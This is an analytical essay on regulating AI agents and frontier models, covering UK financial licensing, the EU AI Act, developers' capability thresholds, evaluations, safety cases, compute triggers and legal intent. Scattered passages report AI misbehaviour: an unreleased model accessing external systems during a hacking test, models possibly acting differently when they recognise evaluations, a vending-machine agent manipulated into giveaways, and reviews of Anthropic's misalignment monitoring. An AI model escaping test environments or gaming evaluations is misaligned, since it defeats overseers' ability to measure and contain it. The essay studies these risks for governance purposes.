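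An unlicensed assistant that has read the nurse's bank statements could tailor its answer to her more closely than targeted support allows. Regulated firms complain that this is unfair. But only about 9% of consumers get traditional advice, so many people who ask an assistant would otherwise get no help. Mills counts this extra help as a possible benefit and suggests that the FCA might later let regulated firms give more individual support through AI.

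Mills recommended that the FCA spend three to six months studying how people use general-purpose AI for financial matters before deciding whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things alone. The Treasury also has an intermediate option, the Designated Activities Regime, which lets it make rules for a specific activity without requiring everyone who performs it to be fully authorised. This could suit AI assistants, because a rule about paid recommendations could cover chatbot companies without requiring them all to be authorised as financial advisers.

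### Whether chatbots already give advice

The FCA holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit and that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett challenges the idea that users of these chatbots are not receiving regulated advice, and tests it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice.

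The case against the FCA is that an activity-based rule should depend on the activity. If a nurse types in her age, salary and savings, and the chatbot tells her which fund to buy, the answer has the same function as an adviser's letter. The maker's intended purpose for the chatbot seems irrelevant. By relying on the tool's general purpose, the FCA introduces something close to a product category into a system that is supposed to ignore labels.

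The FCA's best reply is probably that the law regulates activities carried on by way of business. A company that sells help with everything from recipes to computer code is not obviously in the business of investment advice. British law makes a similar allowance for newspapers, which can print share tips without a licence if advice is not the publication's principal purpose. But a chatbot can take the nurse's circumstances into account, while a newspaper gives the same tip to every reader. The reply is also weaker if a company advertises its general-purpose assistant as a way to manage money.

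EconoTimes reports an FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, in which 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a larger survey, only 40% knew that they would have no formal route to redress over investment advice from a general-purpose tool. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, has asked AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". Disclaimers could correct these misunderstandings, but they would not give the nurse anyone to complain to if the fund was unsuitable.

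The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI. In October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said that it would not advocate legislative change either (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). This is in tension with Mills's advice to seek new powers, although the FCA says it is working on six of Mills's seven recommendations.

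### From answering to acting

British regulators have been firmer about agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers in which the regulators set out what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market.

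The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it. Companies have to assess what their agents do. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

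One assistant could do several jobs for the nurse, and each would need a separate assessment.

| What the assistant does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Explains how a fund differs from a savings account | Probably none |
| Gathers her balances from three banks | Account information services |
| Tells her which fund to buy | Investment advice, although the FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit |
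| Introduces her to a lender | Credit broking |
| Pays her bills from her bank account | Payment services |

The FCA's approach treats the third job differently from the others. A general-purpose assistant can apparently name a fund without a licence, but its maker may need one if the assistant buys the fund. A practical reason for this distinction is that the nurse can still ignore a recommendation. That reason will become less convincing as people come to accept their assistants' recommendations without much thought.

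The FCA acknowledges that the personal context available to AI models can make the legal questions harder (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). It also says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. It has not yet had to show how it would do so against a foreign company whose agent handles British customers' money among hundreds of other tasks.

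### One agent on Monday and Tuesday

The EU's AI Act, though not a licensing law, also imposes duties before a product reaches the market. Most of these duties depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act classes analysing and filtering job applications as a high-risk use.

Suppose a twelve-person engineering firm in Lyon subscribes to a general office agent. On Monday the agent books train tickets to a trade fair. On Tuesday a manager forwards 80 job applications and asks it for the best ten. The agent's software has not changed overnight, but Tuesday's task could cost somebody a job. How the Act applies depends largely on what the provider wrote:

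- If the provider advertised the agent for "everything from travel to hiring", the agent was high-risk on Monday too. The provider owes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and design for human oversight, even if most customers only book trains.
- If the provider described an office assistant and did not mention hiring, the agent probably was not high-risk when the firm bought it. The 80 applicants then lack protections they would have had if the firm had used a specialised hiring tool.
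- If the manager's request changed the agent's intended purpose, the Act treats the engineering firm as the new provider. The firm would then have to document and test software that it did not build and cannot inspect.

It is unclear whether a single request can change a system's intended purpose. If it can, the original provider normally has to help the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. A sentence like that in the terms of use could leave the engineering firm responsible for almost everything.

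Gardhouse and colleagues trace the difficulty to the Act's origins in product safety law. Such law works best for a system with clear limits when it goes on sale, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of work between its developers and users. Agents lack these features, and users often know much less about an agent than its developers do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators should focus less on the individual model or system and more on how people deploy agents, with more continuous monitoring by public institutions.

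In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed the opposite default. High-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that people could use in high-risk ways, unless the provider excluded all those uses. The exclusion would have to be in good faith, and would not count if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. The final Act dropped this approach and put separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

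The Council's idea would suit agents better if the exclusion had to work in practice as well as on paper. An agent that can choose the best ten of 80 applicants can usually recognise that it is choosing applicants, which ordinary software can rarely do. Its maker could therefore train it to refuse or to hand the task to a version that meets the requirements. A manager could still disguise the task, perhaps by asking the agent to rank 80 biographies for a dinner invitation, but the employer would then find it hard to blame the maker.

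A legislature could also place more of the duty on whoever uses the agent for hiring. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from relying heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. This kind of rule would apply to Tuesday's request regardless of what the agent's maker had written. But an audit is most useful for a tool that scores everyone the same way, and a general agent may apply different criteria each time someone asks.

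None of the Act's high-risk duties would yet protect the 80 applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed some of these duties to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers listed uses such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as machinery. Discrimination and data-protection law apply in the meantime.

### Drift into a regulated activity

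An agent can begin a regulated activity that nobody chose, unlike in the Lyon example, where a manager decided to use the agent for hiring. Suppose the nurse tells her assistant to "make my savings work harder". At first it sends her a weekly summary. Then its maker installs a stronger model, and the assistant starts to open accounts with higher interest rates and move money into them. The maker may now be providing payment services, although nobody there decided to enter that business and the nurse's instruction never changed.

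Agents can stray far from their original task. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. After users manipulated it, Claude gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Newer models are more reliable, but they can also do more things for which a company would need a licence.

The "by way of business" test offers the maker less protection than it might expect. Mills says the phrase means continuously and for commercial purposes, so one unplanned loan might not count. But if a company has a million users and its agent arranges an unplanned loan for one in every 1,000 of them each month, that is 1,000 loans a month. The company may also have a defence to a criminal charge if it took all reasonable precautions. That would help a company that tested for the problem and blocked it, but probably not one that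 gave its agent broad powers and never looked at the results.

The FCA has anticipated drift to some extent. Albu reports that some products will need authorisation at launch and others may need it later, and the FCA intends to assess how services change over time. However, a model update can change an agent's activities within an afternoon, while a company may wait months for a licence. Until it has one, it would have to stop the agent from performing the new activity.

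A company can fairly easily keep its agent out of an activity it has no licence for when that activity requires access to something. An agent without permission to make payments cannot provide payment services, so the company can withhold the permission until it has a licence. Advice is harder to prevent because it requires only words. A company can train its agent not to recommend particular funds, but it would still need to check samples of real conversations to see whether the training worked.

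### Splitting an activity

A business that wants to avoid a licence might divide the work so that no single agent performs the whole activity. For example, one agent could interview the nurse about her finances, a second turn her answers into a risk score, a third match the score to a fund, and a fourth place the order. Together they do what an investment adviser and a broker would do, but perhaps none does enough to need a licence.

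If the four agents belong to one company, splitting the work among them should not let the company avoid regulation. The law regulates the company, and if the acts of all its agents count as the company's own, a regulator can consider them together, just as a bank is still regulated when one clerk takes a deposit and another records it.

The problem is more serious when the agents belong to four companies. British law deals with part of it by defining some activities broadly. "Arranging" investments can include helping to set up a purchase, even if that help would not be enough to bring it about. Merely providing a means of communication is excluded. Activities are easier to divide among companies under American law. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, a company that held only one of the two keys needed to move a customer's cryptocurrency was not a money transmitter, because it did not accept and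 send the money itself. This seems right for a company that provides a spare key for security, but a group of companies could use the same reasoning to divide a payment business among themselves.

Splitting work among agents could also weaken the AI Act. The Act exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. An employer could use one agent to put the 80 applications into a table, another to remove incomplete ones and a third to rank the rest. The first might qualify for the exemption, but the third would not, because ranking applicants is the decision the Act is meant to regulate. The Act also denies the exemption to any system that profiles people, which limits how much of the work an employer could exempt by dividing it.

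The four companies need not have coordinated. The nurse's assistant might find the other three agents online and pay each a few pence for its part. She would then be the only person connected to the whole transaction, and she needs no licence to invest her own money. A legislature could make the assistant's supplier responsible for the combined result, because its agent chose the other agents and saw all their answers. That rule would not cover people who run an assistant on their own computer using a freely available model, since there may be no supplier. They would be in much the same position as someone who picks a fund after reading four websites, which has never required a licence.

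## Safety policies triggered by capability

AI developers' safety policies depend on what a model can do, unlike licences, which depend on a business's activities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. Eight companies explain when they would halt their plans, and seven explain how they would bring out a model's full ability in tests.

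### From a harm to a safeguard

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to cut off a city's water. It would typically go through five steps:

1. It names the harm, here an attack on the computers that control the pumps.
2. It describes an ability that would make the harm much more likely, such as breaking into well-defended networks without an expert's help.
3. It tests the model, perhaps on copies of real control systems, with the tools an attacker would have.
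4. Someone at the company judges whether the model has reached the threshold.
5. If it has, the company adds safeguards. It might block hacking requests, let only vetted security firms use the full model, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Some thresholds depend on how an AI system is used as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists "capability or usage" thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It covers systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, partly because people rely on them heavily and give them wide access to sensitive assets. An agent with access to the company's training code might meet this threshold even if an identical agent without that access would not. The company can therefore cross the threshold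 by giving an existing model more access, without training a new one.

### Three policies on the same weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The table's account of how Google DeepMind approves a release comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

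| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | "High": the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Main safeguard | Filters on requests and answers, with exceptions for trusted users, and protection against theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before release | A documented argument that broad release is safe, and protection against theft |
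| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |

All three thresholds are function-based, but words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" require judgment to apply. "Help" also has to be measured against a baseline. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could release a series of models that each helped only slightly more than the last and never reach the threshold.

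The policies have changed a good deal since the start of 2025. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delay its most capable models when it clearly leads its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match.

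The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A threshold that doesn't oblige anyone to stop mostly creates a duty to assess and report, though Anthropic may be right that it would achieve little by pausing on its own. Its promise on basic chemical and biological weapons is firmer, because it says it will maintain or improve its existing protections whatever other companies do.

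The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework reduced its thresholds to two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems in August 2026 during an internal test of its hacking ability. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began to rewrite the framework. A policy that required safeguards only at release would not yet have applied to this model.

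Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in some areas. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

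### A hundred failures

It is usually easier to show that something happened than that it could happen. A bank's records can prove that an agent sent $5,000, and one successful break-in during a test can prove that a model is able to break in. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because failures may only mean that the testers haven't found the right method or tried often enough.

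Suppose a model makes 100 independent attempts to break into a test network and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The developer therefore can't rule out a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, and the attacker could still expect one success in 1,000 attempts.

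The true rate may be zero. But the calculation overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that real targets resemble the test network. If the model is good at exploiting a flaw that the test network lacks, another 3,000 attempts on that network won't reveal that skill.

People can also make a model more capable after the tests without retraining it. They can write better instructions, connect it to a program that scans for weaknesses, or split an attack among several agents. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its own tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best, but it saw little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that they may do so more often than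 the company believes.

Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied on past trends, the model's mistakes in a more open-ended task and a little extra information from Anthropic. That seems a reasonable way to form an estimate, but another evaluator could disagree based on the same evidence. By February 2026 Anthropic had found that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research.

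### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic's November decisions concerned its threshold for automated research and development (R&D). The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

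Progress has doubled, in this sense, when one year brings as much of it as two normal years would. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and improve their methods threefold, "effective" computing power grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Doubled progress would then mean growth of about 81-fold in a single year, which is a much stricter condition than making each researcher twice as productive.

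The July revision also addressed the case in which AI tools would have doubled the pace of progress, but a chip shortage kept growth at nine. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating. Whether the company crosses the threshold therefore depends partly on how many chips it can buy, although its policy calls it a capability threshold.

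METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared five days before Anthropic announced its own decision. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes what followed. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

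Zinner points out that these two documents are compatible, because one concerned a single model and the other concerned where the company's research was heading. Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare, but outsiders can hardly check the forecast. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If that is true, the public will often be unable to see the best evidence about this threshold.

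Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop anything. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects and test its models' behaviour systematically. A risk report that covers a model over the threshold needs an outside review if the public version omits important information. This requirement may not apply yet, because Anthropic based its decision on future models.

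Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause may reduce misuse by customers, but it would do less about accelerating research unless Anthropic also limited how its own staff use the models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and proposes legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

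### METR's October review

METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's August 2026 report on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also gave "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

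They were much less satisfied with the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, similarly found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

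If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that reassurance no longer holds when a more capable model replaces it. People can therefore agree that today's risk is low and still seriously doubt that next year's will be. Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have access similar to an employee's, which should help them see more than they could from a report written by the company under review.

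### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. OpenAI adopted the method for its models in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

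For the attack on the water supply, a developer could argue that its model can't break into such systems, or that it can but the safeguards would stop an attacker. The second argument would need evidence that filters block most requests for help with the attack, that monitors catch the rest quickly and that thieves can't steal the weights. With a safety case, it matters less whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. The review before staff use also covers the period of internal use before release, which a release threshold misses, although a model can do damage during research too, as OpenAI found in August.

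Anthropic made a similar change in version 3.0 of its safety policy. It had found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and choose the controls that support it. The drawback is that outsiders can check a list more easily than an argument.

A safety case can also describe a safeguard that isn't working. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers, that went unnoticed for eleven months. A safety case written during those months would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

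The biggest difference from the oil industry is that an oil company submits its safety case to a regulator, while an AI developer mostly submits one to its own executives. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make safety cases and whether those cases are good enough. OpenAI has called on Congress to make capability-based safety rules mandatory.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers still choose most of their own thresholds, but they can now be penalized for ignoring them. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its main framework includes internal practices that go beyond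 what the law requires. Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance document has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company.

### Counting computation

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need testing. Compute is a proxy for capability that developers can estimate before training begins. Lawmakers can't use test results to make this decision, because they would have to test every model first.

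| Law | Training compute, in operations | Further condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 | None, but the developer can argue that its model is not risky | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | The main duties need annual revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

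TensorFeed, a technology site, describes SB 53 as narrow by design because it leaves smaller companies alone. The American compute thresholds are ten times the European one, so some models meet only the European threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that it posed a systemic risk, while neither American law would cover it.

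These figures also affect the companies' own documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the models that the California and EU definitions cover, so its scope depends largely on compute even though its purpose is to manage dangerous capabilities.

Training compute is a weaker proxy for capability when users can spend more compute running the finished model. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt, and an automatic check can recognise a correct solution. Running the model 100 times raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, although its training compute is unchanged. A model can also think for longer before each answer, or divide a job among helpers, as Anthropic's 999 agents did with their proof.

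Run-time computation costs money, so a criminal with a small budget may get less from a model than a government would. A larger training run also usually makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Training compute therefore still helps identify the developers worth watching. But a legislature can't easily fix the problem by adding a run-time threshold, because users decide how much computation to buy after the developer has finished its tests. It makes more sense to require developers to test a model with as much run-time computation as a serious attacker could afford.

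### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending trigger does not require anyone to measure a model. They argue that many risks come from how a developer protects its weights, what it lets models do inside the company and whether it takes warnings seriously. Duties on the company as a whole can cover all of these practices, as well as unreleased models like the one that escaped OpenAI's test environment in August.

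Spending is also easier to audit than the ability to help build a weapon, and a developer can't reduce it by using more computation at run time. Company groups might divide their research among subsidiaries, but a law can add up the subsidiaries' spending. The revenue test in California and New York is weaker in one respect, because a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover that laboratory.

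The main risk is that a small company produces a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training on a larger model's answers. A spending threshold would not cover that company, and a compute threshold might not either, since that kind of training can need much less computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also does not specify what a covered company must do about a particular model. It seems best to use spending to decide who must test and report, and capability to decide which safeguards each model needs. An outside evaluator would then know which companies to visit even when nobody agreed on what their models could do.

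### Counting an agent's steps

In a 2025 position paper, *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Takayuki Osogami argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions that agents take on their own rather than training compute. Osogami considers training compute a poor guide to the danger from agents because much of their ability comes from computation at run time. Actions are also easier to observe than all their effects on the world.

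Basing the trigger on how autonomously an agent operates would replace a capability trigger with something closer to an activity trigger. An agent that asks for approval after every three steps would count as less autonomous than one that takes 2,000 steps overnight, even if both used the same model. Companies that run agents usually log the agents' actions, so an inspector could check the trigger without estimating what the model might do under ideal conditions.

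The length of a sequence is still only a proxy for danger. Suppose a law required human approval after every 500 actions. An agent that renamed 10,000 photos would need approval about 20 times, while one that emptied a bank account in 12 actions would never need it. An agent could also hand its job to a helper after 499 actions, so the law would have to count their actions together. People asked for approval 20 times may also stop reading what they approve.

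A regulator could give more weight to actions such as moving money or changing passwords. That would work better than counting every step equally, but the rule would start to resemble activity-based licensing, which also requires listing the risky activities in advance. Step counts seem most useful for deciding how often an agent needs supervision, and less useful for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

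### A model anyone can download

Many safeguards in these policies work only while the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can block requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close attackers' accounts. The developer can't do any of this once people have the weights on their own computers.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made its weights public on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

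The safeguard was a sensible choice because users can often retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, but adding knowledge it never had is harder. The safeguard's effect was modest, however. The failure rate rose from 9.5% to 19%, so the model still succeeded about four times in five. If failures were random, a second attempt would raise the success rate to about 96%. The real gain would probably be smaller because some tasks are harder than others, but users could also give the model hacking manuals to consult or train it on the missing material.

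Suppose someone does this and puts the improved model into an agent that attacks water companies. Several parties might have to act:

- **The developer.** If the original training took more than 10^25 operations, the EU's rules on systemic risk apply even though the weights are public. The developer has to assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. California also requires covered developers to report critical safety incidents. But no developer can recall the copies people have already downloaded.
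- **The person who retrained it.** Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Restoring a hacking ability could take far less than that.
- **A company that hosts the model or rents out the computers.** It can remove the files or close the attacker's account if it learns of the attack. It can't do anything about a copy on the attacker's own machines.
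- **The person who runs the agent.** Laws against hacking apply, but mostly after an attack or an attempt, and no developer's safety policy binds this person.

A capability threshold affects a downloadable model mostly before release, when the developer can still keep the weights private. This makes the limits of testing more serious. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model on its own servers can add a filter the same day, but once Moonshot has released a model's weights, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people use it. Apart from proposals to place duties on agents themselves, the remaining protection is to make the targets harder to attack. For example, a developer that finds a dangerous hacking ability before publishing the weights could give water companies early access to the model so that they can find and repair their own weaknesses first.

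## Rules that depend on intent, knowledge or care

Hacking laws are only partly function-based, because they generally require intent as well as the act of breaking into a computer. A person who sends an agent to break into a water company's computers commits a crime because they meant the break-in to happen. If an office manager asks an agent to find out why the water bill is so high, and the agent guesses a password and reads the water company's records, the act is the same, but the manager did not intend it. Lawyers call the forbidden act the *actus reus* and the required state of mind the *mens rea*.

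### Intent, knowledge and care

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder hires no staff and leaves the work to unsupervised AI agents. One agent prepares the pitch to investors. Suppose the pitch claims 10,000 paying customers when the company's files show 600, and an investor puts in $200,000 and loses it. The investor's rights depend on what someone intended, knew or should have done.

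| Requirement | Rough meaning | In the start-up's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting a result, or knowing that it is practically certain | Someone wanted the investor to rely on the false figure |
| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact | Someone knew that the figure was false |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious risk | Someone realised that the figure might well be false and used it anyway |
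| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take | Someone should have checked the figure |

Fraud generally requires that a person make a false statement, know that it is false or be reckless about it, and intend someone else to rely on it. If an AI agent writes a pitch containing a false figure and the founder never reads it, the founder may have none of these states of mind. The agent has the correct figure in its files, but it is not a person. The investor may therefore have no claim for fraud, even though the claim would be strong if the founder had written the same pitch.

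Negligence is easier to apply to software because it compares conduct with a standard. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which did not require proof of what the chatbot or anyone at the airline knew.

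But even negligence depends partly on knowledge, because, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes, what counts as reasonable often depends on what a person knew. The founder was careless not to read the pitch if the agent had invented figures before, but less clearly so if its last fifty documents were accurate. American negligence law also gives limited protection against purely financial losses, so it would not always help an investor who could not prove fraud.

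### Whose knowledge counted in *Quoine v. B2C2*

The law of mistake can also depend on knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) had to decide whose knowledge counts when two computer programs make a contract. The trades came about through a chain of errors:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. This program normally supplied most of the orders on Quoine's exchange, and it stopped creating new ones for trades between ether and bitcoin.
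2. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the thin list of remaining orders that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
3. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it had too little information to calculate one.
4. Thirteen trades went through at about 10 bitcoin per ether, some 250 times the market price of 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

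Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what B2C2 knew or should have known, and no human at B2C2 knew of the trades until they were over.

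Four of the five judges looked to what the programmer knew. He was Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had designed almost all the software. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They also took into account anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. They accepted that Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost on this point. In any case, they thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

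The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the court should ask how a human trader would have reacted on learning what had happened. B2C2 in effect answered this the next morning, when it sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since the error was obvious and nobody else had yet relied on them. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a human check, so a court should not add one afterwards. That is a good answer to professional traders, but it is less convincing when a shopper's agent orders 100 mugs.

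### When nobody chose the price

B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. The majority relied on this when it looked to the programmer's knowledge. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind matters when a system whose output can vary makes a contract without human involvement.

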